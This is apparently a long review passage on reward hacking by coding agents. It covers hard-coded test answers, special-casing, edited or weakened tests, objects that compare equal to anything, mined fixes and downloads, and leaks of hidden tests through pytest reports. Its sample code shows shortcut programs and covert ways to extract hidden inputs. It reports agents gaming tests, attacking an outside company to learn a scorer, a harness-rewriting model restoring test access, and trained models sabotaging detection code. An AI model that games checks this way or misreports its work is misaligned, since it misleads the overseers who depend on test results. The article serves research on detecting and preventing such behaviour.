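After reading `input [3, 1, 2, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3`, the policy can leave the fault in the first median program and add two lines:

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2, 4]:
        return 2.5
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

Four of the five tests now pass, and the next message is `input [10, 20]: expected 15, got 20`. The model adds a second branch for that input, and its third submission passes all five tests, although the last line of the code is still wrong.

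Three attempts, the number Gehring and colleagues allowed, are just enough here because two tests fail and the environment reports one at a time.

### Shortcuts without an obvious branch

A model usually puts a longer list of answers into a lookup table, such as `{(3, 1, 2, 4): 2.5, (10, 20): 15}`, which the program checks before doing anything else. If the program can open the test file while it runs, it can read the answers from there instead.

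Other shortcuts contain none of the expected outputs:

```python
def median(xs):
    ys = sorted(xs)
    if len(ys) == 4: return ys[1] + 0.5
    if len(ys) == 2: return ys[0] + 5
    return ys[len(ys)//2]
```

This program returns 2.5 and 15 for the two failing tests. Its conditions look like general properties of a list, but its answer for four numbers is right only when the middle two are 1 apart, and its answer for two numbers is right only when they are 10 apart. A check that searches the code for values from the tests would find neither 2.5 nor 15. The graphics program in Gallego's experiment used the same kind of shortcut, a special path for `d` equal to 2.

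In larger projects, a test often creates objects, files or settings, called fixtures, before it calls the code. A program can recognise the fixture instead of the input. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives an example from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation for Python projects. GPT-4.1 added code that checked whether the caller wanted an attribute named `other_method`, the name used in the test, and if so returned "different_string", the answer the test required.

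### Where an honest special case ends

Correct programs contain special cases too. A median function should probably raise an error for an empty list, which has no median. A table of the number of days in each month is a lookup table, but it covers every month.

A branch that returns 2.5 for `[3, 1, 2, 4]` gives the correct median, but it is still hard-coded, because nothing in the definition of a median sets that list apart from `[7, 5, 6, 8]`. If someone changed the numbers in the test, a branch for empty lists or for lists of even length would still work, but the hard-coded branch would become useless.

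Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's safety tests, distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. According to the passages Taucher (2025) quotes in a forum post, hard-coding means writing programs that "directly output expected values", and special-casing means writing "insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests. The branch for `[3, 1, 2, 4]` is hard-coding, and `ys[1] + 0.5` is special-casing. Special-casing is much harder to identify, because any program with a bug is insufficiently general. A program is special-cased rather than just buggy if the policy was trying to fit the tests instead of solve the task, and the finished code may not show which it was doing.

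Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, had to decide several such cases while building a benchmark of reward hacking, the general name for earning a reward in a way its designer did not intend:

- **Formatting known answers:** One program computed its answers properly, then compared them with the values in the tests to print each with the number of decimal places the checker demanded. They did not count this as reward hacking, because the program had solved the problem and the required format was arbitrary.
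- **Agreeing with a wrong test:** One problem asked for positive integers, but a test required the answer "3 0" for the input 27. GPT-5 wrote special logic to produce it. They counted this as reward hacking, because the model had put passing the test above writing a correct program.
- **Guessing for large inputs:** One program searched every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for large ones. They called such programs heuristic solutions, which are undesirable but not blatant hacks.

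The hardest case is a problem with many right answers and a checker that accepts only one. One task asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, and for the input 1 the checker accepts only 20250126 and 1. That pair is valid, so a program that returns it gives users a correct answer. But no method of solving the problem would lead to 20250126, so a policy almost has to copy it from the tests.

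### Seven ways to pass without debugging

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) looked for shortcuts in the work of Qwen-Turbo, an Alibaba model used as a coding agent. The agent had to fix real software projects. An automated review checked the record of each attempt for seven suspicious behaviours, and an attempt could show more than one.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of attempts | Of these, passed the tests |
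| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible-test overfitting | fits code to tests, fixtures or expected strings it can read | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | searches the project's version history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | chooses its final changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | changes test settings, time limits or which tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
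| External fix lookup | searches the web for the bug or its fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | downloads or copies the actual fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | weakens tests, skips them or changes expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Across all attempts, 60.0% passed. Attempts that overfit to the visible tests passed less often than average, but this doesn't show that overfitting is unhelpful, because an agent stuck on a hard task may be more likely to study the tests for hints. Copying the fix was rare and seems to have worked well.

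The 30% figure also covers more than hard-coding, since the category includes any logic shaped around a visible test. The paper's own example is debatable. An agent working on Carbon, a date library for PHP, noticed that the tests set the conversion factors between units of time to their defaults and required calendar arithmetic, so it wrote code that chose its method by checking whether the factors were the defaults. The Qwen Team warns that this might fail in other situations, but it might also be what the library's users want.

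### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues avoided these judgements by changing the tests to contradict the task description and telling the models to follow the description. A model could then pass a task only by breaking its instructions, so the share of tasks it passed is its cheating rate.

Each task has two versions. In the one-off version, a single expected output is wrong. For the median task, `median([3, 1, 2, 4]) == 2.5` might become `== 3.5`. The conflicting version keeps the original line and adds the wrong one, so the same call has to return both 2.5 and 3.5.

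The tasks were 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered test that passed with either the original fix or no fix. They had no reference solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they could not check those tests the same way. By default, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received a report on the failed tests after each submission. The researchers instructed them not to modify the tests and to stop if a test was flawed.

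GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The LiveCodeBench set-up was simpler, with the tests in the prompt and no tools, so GPT-5 had no test file to edit, though it could still have hard-coded the answers it read. Models generally cheated more when they had more tools. They also cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks than on altered versions of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat on its tests.

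The one-off version needs only one special case, and OpenAI's models mostly used one. The conflicting version is harder to pass, because a branch that recognises `[3, 1, 2, 4]` can return only one of the two answers the tests expect. GPT-5 got around this by writing a class whose values counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different answer the second time. OpenAI's o3 made two objects unequal at first and equal after the test had compared their order.

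Claude models and Qwen3-Coder usually edited the tests, which made up more than 79% of their cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. On the same tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods at least 14% of the time: editing tests, adding special cases, altering comparisons and storing state. Claude Opus 4 sorted the cheating attempts by method, so the exact shares depend on how it classified them.

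Some cheating looks like ordinary engineering. In one task, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, use the settings `database` and `password` instead of the outdated `db` and `passwd`. The altered test required the outdated value to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as preserving backward compatibility. Another copy of Claude, asked to look for cheating, accepted the explanation. Language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

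### What changed the cheating rate

The researchers also varied the conditions. These are cheating rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

| Change | Models | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several submissions instead of one | average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
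| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The first row comes closest to a test of feedback. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate by five points on tasks the models could not solve. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

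However, the agents in both conditions could open the test file, see every expected output and run the tests themselves before submitting anything. The comparison therefore measures the effect of repeated submissions, not of more detailed messages. An environment that hides its tests and prints an expected output after each failure might produce a larger or smaller effect.

Cheating may also explain part of the rise from 80% to 83%. The researchers examined some of the attempts that a monitor had flagged on the unaltered tasks, and most involved cheating by editing tests or adding special cases.

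Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but also lowered the pass rate on the unaltered tasks, which suggests that the tests contained information the agents needed. The fall in cheating is partly a result of how it was measured, because an agent that can't see a contradictory expected output has almost no chance of matching it, even if it is willing to cheat. The few agents that still passed the contradictory tests mostly seemed to have written code that accepted a wide range of behaviour, in case the tests contained surprises.

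Read-only tests were a compromise that let the agents see the expected outputs but not gain from editing the file, because the researchers restored the original before scoring. Performance on the unaltered tasks recovered. Cheating fell most for models that relied on editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but agents could still cheat by adding special cases or altering comparisons. Protecting the test file in a training environment therefore doesn't remove the risk of printing its contents in a message.

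On the contest problems, stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. With instructions only to write a program that followed the description and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. With stricter instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor their code to it, the rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. None of the prompts changed performance on the original problems by a statistically significant amount.

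The option to stop let the agent end a task by submitting a phrase when it found an error in the task. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models, and it slightly reduced performance on the unaltered tasks.

One reasonable objection to the whole design, from Gabor and colleagues, is that many of the recorded violations corrected a wrong test. Such corrections break the instruction not to edit tests, but a programmer might welcome them. Impossible tasks also leave a model with no honest way to pass, so the violation rates are weak evidence of what it would do when a real solution is possible.

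### Hard-coding on problems that can be solved

*EvilGenie* (first published in November 2025, revised in May 2026) fills part of that gap. It uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all with sound tests. The agent works in a folder that contains the problem, a file of visible tests and a script that runs them. When a test fails, the script prints the input, the program's output and the expected output. The agent can also open and edit the test file. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents.

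They sorted the problems into 145 with sound tests and nine "ambiguous" ones, where the checker rejected some right answers or a test was wrong. Three commercial coding agents attempted every problem:

| Number of programs | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-coded, 145 sound problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic, 145 sound problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
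| Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The agents hard-coded answers in four of 435 attempts (just under 1%) when the tests were sound, even though every expected output was available to them. They did so in nine of 27 attempts when the tests were ambiguous. A wrong or overly strict test seems much more likely to lead to hard-coding than seeing the answer alone, though nine problems are too few to give a precise rate.

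Claude Code's 30 heuristic programs are harder to interpret, because some may have been shaped by the visible answers, while others may just have been the model's best attempt at a hard problem in the ten minutes allowed.

Hard-coding did not always work. In the three cases on sound problems, Claude Code hard-coded the expected outputs of only a few visible tests and usually still failed others. It often then went back to looking for a real solution. A researcher who examines only programs that pass would miss such cases.

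The hidden tests only roughly separated honest attempts from dishonest ones. Fourteen programs from the three agents passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic programs also passed the hidden tests, because the tests did not cover the inputs those programs got wrong.

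Models also hard-coded answers more often on the ambiguous problems than on the impossible contest problems. With the same kind of tools, GPT-5 cheated on 44% of the ambiguous problems but about 0% of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 33% and about 5%. Gabor and colleagues think models may be more willing to copy an answer that is right, though arbitrary, than one that contradicts the task. The agents in the LiveCodeBench study also had strict instructions to stop if a test was flawed, which could explain much of the difference.

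The revised version includes newer models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all run with the same simple set of tools. Hacking rates showed no clear trend over time across all developers, but fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. This could mean that newer models are less inclined to hack, or that they can now solve these problems and would still hack on harder ones.

### Where the copied values came from

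A model can find an expected output in the task description, in a test file or in a failure message. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026), most of the hard-coded programs used values the agent had read from the test file. In others, the agent copied a worked example from the problem statement without opening any file. Gomez doesn't report how many programs fell into each group.

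The study has no separate category for values copied from a failure message. In an environment like this one, the same value can appear in both the file and the script's output. The model used to judge hard-coding read only the problem and the final program, so it could not tell where a value had come from. The results therefore confirm that agents copy answers they can read, but not that they do so more often when a failure message prints them.

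Gomez mainly wanted to find out whether agents would report a faulty test if they had a way to do so. The experiment used the nine ambiguous problems from *EvilGenie* and eight models newer than those in the table above. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 attempts per condition. In some conditions, the agent had a tool to send reports to a human reviewer. In some, it had a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hard-coding outputs.

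| What the agent had | Hard-coded programs | Attempts with edited test files | Total, as a share of 360 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 50 | 35 | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 12 | 23 | 9.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 5.3% |

The policy and the tool together nearly eliminated hard-coding, and the share of problems solved did not fall. Six of the eight models stopped hacking altogether, and the 19 remaining cases all came from the other two, both Gemini models. A short instruction in the prompt alone did much less, leaving the total at 16.9%.

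Without the tool or the policy, even strong recent models commonly hard-coded answers. GPT-5.3 Codex did so in 10 of 45 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Fable 5 in five. Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that hacked in at least 8% of attempts, so the average for all recent models would be lower.

Edited test files are a less reliable sign of dishonesty. Agents edited tests in 95 attempts across the four conditions. In 70 of these, the agent also wrote a correct solution, and its edit repaired a faulty test or made the test accept other right answers. Agents mentioned the edit in their final submission in only three of the 95 attempts.

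The agents often knew that a test was faulty but didn't mention it in their answers. Across all conditions, including the one with only the short instruction, they raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of attempts, and in their submissions in 12%. Agents almost never hacked in attempts where they used the reporting tool.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the tool, because the instructions that accompanied it also told the agents that reporting a problem was always better than gaming the tests. Without the tool or the policy, models hacked on one of the nine problems in 2.5% of attempts and on another in 77.5%, so a different set of faulty tests could have given quite different totals.

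### Rates that developers report

One measurement in Anthropic's system cards uses coding tasks chosen because they tempt models to hack. Gabor and colleagues report the results from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time, and a classifier flagged 14% of its attempts as reward hacking. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. The card gives few details of the classifier, and Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether the 5% was a share of all attempts or only of those that had passed the visible tests.

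A second method uses impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the rates were:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told not to hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

These figures cover reward hacking in general, so they don't give a separate rate for hard-coding. A model can honestly solve the tasks behind Sonnet 4.5's 1% but not those behind the later Mythos Preview's 37.5%, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic's models got worse. Anthropic (2025) published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May of that year and corrected the impossible-task results in September, so early copies contain wrong numbers for those tasks.

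All these rates describe finished models. A policy in training could hard-code much more often because, unlike those models, it is rewarded for passing tests.

### Whether the habit spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on tests, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those methods. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to tests. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Safety training based on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable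 worked better. It still cheated on the coding tasks but misbehaved much less elsewhere, which suggests that how it understood the cheating also mattered. However, these cheats were cruder than hard-coding. The model ended the test program early with a signal of success, returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or changed how the testing software reported its results. A model that learns to hard-code an answer, such as returning 2.5 for `[3, 1, 2, 4]`, may not generalise in the same way, particularly if it has come to treat the expected output as part of the task.

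## How error messages leak the contents of hidden tests

Many environments keep their test files where the policy cannot open them, so that it cannot copy the expected outputs. Error messages can still reveal what the files contain. Testing tools are designed for programmers, who usually have the tests in front of them and want as much detail as possible about a failure. By default, pytest, a popular Python testing tool, prints part of the failed test's source code and the values that didn't match.

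### One pytest report, line by line

Suppose the five median tests are hidden, and the two that use lists of even length share one function:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("size", [4, 2])
def test_even_length(size):
    cases = load_cases()
    xs, expected = cases[size]
    assert median(xs) == expected
```

The `parametrize` line makes pytest run the function twice, first with `size` set to 4 and then with 2. The inputs and expected outputs are in a separate data file, so the source contains neither. The policy submits the program that returns the upper middle value. If the environment stops at the first failure and tells pytest to show local variables, the policy reads this:

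```
___________________________ test_even_length[4] ____________________________

size = 4

    @pytest.mark.parametrize("size", [4, 2])
    def test_even_length(size):
        cases = load_cases()
        xs, expected = cases[size]
>       assert median(xs) == expected
E       assert 3 == 2.5
E        +  where 3 = median([3, 1, 2, 4])

cases      = {2: ([10, 20], 15), 4: ([3, 1, 2, 4], 2.5)}
expected   = 2.5
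size       = 4
xs         = [3, 1, 2, 4]

hidden/test_median.py:9: AssertionError
--------------------------- Captured stdout call ---------------------------
read 2 cases from /grader/median_cases.json
========================= short test summary info ==========================
FAILED hidden/test_median.py::test_even_length[4] - assert 3 == 2.5
```

The heading gives the test's name and its parameter, 4. These are enough to show that the program fails on a list of even length, which helps the policy find the fault without revealing an answer. According to pytest's *Parametrizing tests*, numbers, strings and booleans appear in the name as they are, so a test with the expected output as a parameter would reveal the answer in its name, `test_even_length[2.5]`.

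The error message then prints the source code, down to the line that failed, which shows that another test uses a list of two numbers. When test authors write the inputs and expected outputs directly into the `parametrize` line, as they often do, a single failure prints all of them, including those of the tests that passed.

The lines marked `E` contain the input, the expected output and the actual output, which is enough for the policy to hard-code this test. Pytest's *How to write and report assertions in tests* explains that pytest rewrites each `assert` statement before running it so that a failure shows these values, which plain Python would not print.

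The local variables reveal a second test, because `cases` holds the data for both even-length tests. The policy learns that `[10, 20]` should give 15 before that test runs, so it can hard-code both answers in its second submission. It needed a third submission when each message revealed only one answer.

The path `hidden/test_median.py:9` shows where the test is, and the captured output shows where the answers are. A policy with a shell can try to open both files, though knowing their locations is not much use if they are outside its sandbox.

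Captured output can also leak hidden inputs. According to pytest's *How to capture stdout/stderr output*, the report of a failed test normally includes anything the submitted program printed. The program has to receive the hidden inputs to run, so a policy can add `print(xs)` and read them in the next report, even if the environment has removed every value that comes from the test itself.

### Why shorter reports still leak

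pytest has settings that shorten its reports, but most of them remove only one copy of a value that also appears elsewhere. Each row below changes the run above in one way:

| Setting | What disappears | What the policy can still read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `--no-showlocals` | the list of variables | the input, both outputs and the source |
| `--show-capture=no` | the printed text | everything else |
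| `--assert=plain` | both lines of values marked `E` | the input and expected output, in the list of variables |
| `--tb=line` | the source, variables and printed text | the test's name and path, and `assert 3 == 2.5` |
| `--tb=no` | the whole traceback | the same, in the summary at the end |
| `--tb=no -rN` | the traceback and the summary | a dot or an `F` for each test that ran, and the totals |

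The setting `--tb=no` removes the traceback but not the summary, which is controlled by a separate option, `-r`, and lists failures by default. The expected value of 2.5 therefore still appears in the message. Even with both turned off, the row of dots and `F`s shows whether each test passed, provided the run continues past the first failure. In the balanced-brackets task, that was enough to reveal 20 yes-or-no answers in one submission.

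Truncation doesn't hide short answers either. By default, pytest cuts its explanation of a failed comparison after 8 lines or 640 characters, so a median fits easily. When the values are long, the shortened report still shows where they differ. In one example from the documentation, a test compares two lists of five fruits. The report abbreviates both lists but adds `At index 2 diff: 'grapes' != 'orange'`. A policy could copy `'orange'` into its answer, resubmit and read the next difference, recovering a long list one item at a time.

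### The same report after redaction

A safer design is to send pytest's full report to a log that the policy cannot read, and have the environment write a new message from the results. The strictest version that still contains a count would be:

```
incorrect: 3 of 5 hidden tests passed
```

The policy no longer learns that the failures involve lists of even length. A less strict version could add the type of failure:

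```
incorrect: 3 of 5 hidden tests passed
2 wrong values, 0 crashes, 0 timeouts
```

This contains no test names, inputs or outputs, but the policy can infer from it that its program runs to the end and is fast enough, so the method or the arithmetic must be wrong.

The environment can show a little more detail about a crash, because the traceback lines from the submitted program contain only the policy's own code. If a hidden test calls `median([])`, the environment could return `IndexError in solution.py, line 2`. It should leave out the exception's message, because a policy can write `raise ValueError(xs)` to read the hidden input. Python's own error messages can also quote an input, as when `float("12,5")` fails with a message that contains `'12,5'`.

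Even a line number can leak information about the hidden input if the policy deliberately makes its program crash on different lines for different inputs. With 100 possible crash lines, each submission could reveal up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is enough to read a small number. But the policy would have to learn this trick, whereas it can already copy a printed value such as 2.5.

### Leaks in a large training run

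Such leaks seem to be common. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes a training run in which teams of up to nine agents, all using the same 120-billion-parameter model, worked on 147 environments, about a third of them in software. The researchers found that 60 environment repositories returned some form of the reference to the model, which could be a correct answer, a marking scheme or the names of hidden tests. This was the most widespread problem in their audit.

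It usually reached the model in one of three ways. Some environments put it in the feedback text. Others returned a result with several fields, and the software then converted the whole result to text, including metadata that the model did not need. For the median task, the model might read something like this:

```
{"text": "incorrect", "reward": 0,
 "metadata": {"input": [3, 1, 2, 4], "expected": 2.5}}
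```

Some environments leaked answers through exception messages, which they passed on so that agents could try again. Suppose a grader expects a number and the policy returns a string. If the grader stops with `cannot compare 'abc' with 2.5`, the policy can get the expected answer, 2.5, by submitting something malformed, even if the environment's message for a wrong answer is only "incorrect".

SWE-rebench V2, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects, leaked information about its hidden tests through feedback. After every failed submission, the environment listed each hidden test's name and status, and many of the names described what the test checked. The team changed the environments to report only correctness, scores and counts. A policy can still use counts to check yes-or-no guesses one at a time, but counts contain no names or values to copy.

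Zarov and colleagues also changed when the tests enter the sandbox. Several environments had placed the hidden tests in a folder that agents could find. These environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory when an agent submits its work and delete them after grading. The reference answers stay on a separate server.

### How the audit searched the training records

The team reviewed the environments before training and then audited the records of the run every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For every session, the researchers extracted the tool results (text, reward and metadata), the errors and the reason the session ended. They then looked for problems in several ways:

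- They searched for known signs of cheating or leakage, such as commands that read the grader's files, downloads from sites that host code, and text in the feedback that resembled a reference answer.
- They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer earned part of the reward.
- For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did.
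- They checked for impossible results, such as a session with two final grades, and counted sessions lost to software failures.

They confirmed each finding in the raw logs before changing anything. Over the whole run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many types of problem that code review had missed were first found in the training records.

The figure of 60 counts repositories in which the team merged at least one fix for leakage. It doesn't measure how many sessions contained leaked text, how often agents used it, or how much reward they gained. The audit also covered scientific, financial and other environments, so the figure is not a count of coding environments that revealed hidden tests.

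It also cannot provide a leakage rate for other training runs. Another developer's environments may have better or worse error messages, and a model working alone may behave differently from a team of agents with administrator access to its sandbox. Searching for known signs finds only the methods someone has thought of, and rebuilding the three best sessions could miss an agent that used a leak to earn a middling score. The team also repaired environments during the run, so there is no comparison between training with a leak and the same training without it.

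### Automatic changes that restored test access

A later change to the software can undo redaction, and something other than the policy may make that change. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia et al., 2026) trained a coding agent while another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the agent's harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to its environment. It writes the prompts, runs the model's commands, returns the output and decides when an attempt ends. Claude read records of the agent's successes and failures and proposed new versions of the harness. Versions that passed the checks joined a pool of up to eight that the agent used in training.

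A proposed harness could raise the agent's success rate by copying the hidden tests into the agent's prompt. The researchers had switched off this function in the starting version, and an automatic gate rejected any proposal in which it detected an attempt to restore access to the tests. In a separate search with the agent's model fixed, Claude made six proposals over six rounds. Claude tried to restore test access in all six, so the gate rejected them and the search produced no usable harness.

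The paper doesn't explain why the proposals took this form, and they may not have been deliberate cheating. Showing an agent a failed test is a normal way to help it debug, and a model that rewrites a harness to improve results may treat the missing tests as a defect. The effect would be the same either way, and it would also carry over to the final score, because Chen, Xia and colleagues evaluated the trained agent with a harness from the pool. If that harness had revealed the tests, it would have inflated the agent's score of 27.6% on held-out SWE-rebench tasks.

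In the main run, the researchers inspected the code of the five harnesses that had passed the gate and found no access to hidden tests. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out other channels. Six proposals from one search are too few to estimate how often such changes would occur elsewhere. The experiment also didn't test whether the gate alone, or disabling the function alone, would have been enough.

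### What redaction costs

A redacted message makes an honest mistake harder to find, because the model has to come up with a failing input itself. This is hardest when the visible tests don't cover the mistake, as in many of the contest tasks that Adnan and Kuhn's models failed to repair.

Withholding failure detail also makes a faulty test harder to recognise. Suppose a hidden test wrongly expects 3.5 for `[3, 1, 2, 4]`. A policy that reads the full report can see that the test contradicts the task and say so if the environment has a way to report problems. If it reads only "incorrect", it may keep changing a correct program. The concern is realistic, as Zarov and colleagues had to fix or remove wrongly graded or broken tasks in 34 environments. They point out that when an environment mistakenly returns a grade of zero, the algorithm trains on it as a real failure.

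An environment can reduce this problem by using different messages for a wrong program and a broken grader. "The grader failed, and this attempt will not count" reveals nothing about the answer and stops the policy from trying to repair code that may be correct. Researchers still need the full report to find the cause, which is a reason to store it outside the sandbox instead of deleting it. Metadata is a convenient place for such details, but it was one of the main sources of leaks.

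The protective measures also caused problems. In 23 environments, the team had to fix checks that blocked honest work, or graders or output length limits that hid results. The paper groups these problems together, so the number of environments in which redaction itself did harm is unknown.

### When agents find another route

Removing a value from the error message doesn't help if the agent can get it somewhere else. Several environments in Zarov and colleagues' training run gave agents a copy of a software project with its version history. In SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two collections of bug-fixing tasks, the history continued past the start of the task and included the official fix. In SWE-smith, each bug was an uncommitted change, so one command showed the bug and another restored the correct code. The team rebuilt the repositories to contain nothing later than the start of the task.

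In one audit after the clean-up, agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the project or the official fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 sessions with a full reward of 1.0 relied on downloads. The paper interprets this as agents switching to downloads after the clean-up, but it gives no earlier download rate, so some agents may have been using the network all along.

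The team could not always cut off the network completely, because some tasks need to download libraries or models. Instead, it placed a filter outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each request based on its site, path and type. Even a permitted site can contain the answer. For projects written in Go, the public service that distributes libraries also supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to fix, including copies published under other names. The filter therefore has to refuse requests for the task's own project and its copies before it allows the rest of the service.

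Agents may also try to learn how the grading works. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cyber-security evaluation had attacked an outside company, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An agent can get some answers without learning them from the environment. It can build a table of outputs for inputs it is allowed to see, as one did in the Avalon-M1 run using an existing compiler. A model may also remember an answer from earlier training. In a cricket-betting environment based on past matches, agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by a well-calibrated market. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model remembering some of the results, which no change to the environment's messages could prevent.

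## What reinforcement learning does with the feedback

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for the median task. Two compute the median correctly, two hard-code the expected outputs shown in the failure messages, and four are still wrong. What the policy learns from them depends on which tests set the reward.

If the feedback tests also set the reward, the four programs that pass earn 1 and the four that fail earn 0. The mean is 0.5, so the hard-coded programs get the same advantage (reward minus the group's mean) as the correct ones, +0.5, and training makes both more likely. If separate hidden tests set the reward, only the two correct programs earn 1. The mean falls to 0.25, so the correct programs get an advantage of +0.75 and the hard-coded ones get −0.25.

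Some environments count both sets of tests or give partial credit. Suppose there are five feedback tests and five hidden tests, and each set has three odd-length lists and two even-length ones. The wrong programs return the upper middle value for even-length lists, so they pass six of the ten tests. The hard-coded programs pass eight, because they pass all five feedback tests and the three odd-length hidden ones.

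| Tests that set the reward | Reward | Mean | Correct | Hard-coded | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback tests | 1 if all pass | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Hidden tests | 1 if all pass | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both sets | 1 if all pass | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both sets | share of tests passed | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Hidden tests | share of tests passed | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

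Including the feedback tests in the reward does no harm if a program must pass every test to earn the reward and the hidden tests catch hard-coding. With partial credit, hard-coding the answers to the feedback tests earns a small positive advantage.

When hidden tests set the reward, hard-coded programs and honest wrong ones both fail and get the same reward, so training does not favor the honest ones. If all eight programs fail, the hidden tests have no effect because every advantage is 0. If the feedback tests set the reward instead, two hard-coded programs in a group with no correct ones would each get an advantage of +0.75. Using the same tests for feedback and reward is therefore most harmful on tasks the policy cannot yet solve.

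### Training on programs that pass the visible tests

This happened in an early experiment in *Dr. Boot* (van der Vleuten, 2023), a master's thesis on teaching a model to repair its own code. The thesis repeatedly fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, instead of using advantages, but the tests still determined which of its own programs the model learned from.

In each round, the model wrote one program per task. If the program passed, it went into the training set. If it failed, the model received a message and tried again, and a successful repair went into the training set along with the message. If the repair also failed, the reference solution was used instead. Van der Vleuten then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the training set and started the next round.

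The first tasks came from MBPP, where each task has three tests. When the prompt showed all three tests and the same tests were used to select programs for training, the model learned to write an `if` statement for each test. This probably happened because hard-coded programs entered the training set alongside correct ones, so each new copy of the model learned to write more of them. Van der Vleuten then showed the model only the first test while still using all three to select programs. If a program passed the first test but failed another, the model saw only a message that the code was wrong.

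The copied values came from the prompt, not from a failure message, but the selection step would have kept a hard-coded program whatever the source of its values.

Van der Vleuten had a similar difficulty with APPS, whose problem descriptions often include example tests. Many of these were also hidden tests. The two sets matched exactly in 89 of 1,951 problems, and in others they differed only in format. Models that could read the examples during training overfitted to them, so Van der Vleuten removed the examples from the training prompts and replaced the expected and actual outputs in the messages with a notice that the output did not match.

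The examples would have been a poor source of feedback anyway. Reference solutions passed the hidden tests for 93% of the training problems but passed the extracted examples for only 61%, so the feedback would often have reported faults in correct programs. The experiment is weak evidence of how much removing the outputs hurt the model, because every model trained on APPS solved less than 1% of the test problems when it always chose the most likely next token.

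### Separate tests in a reinforcement learning run

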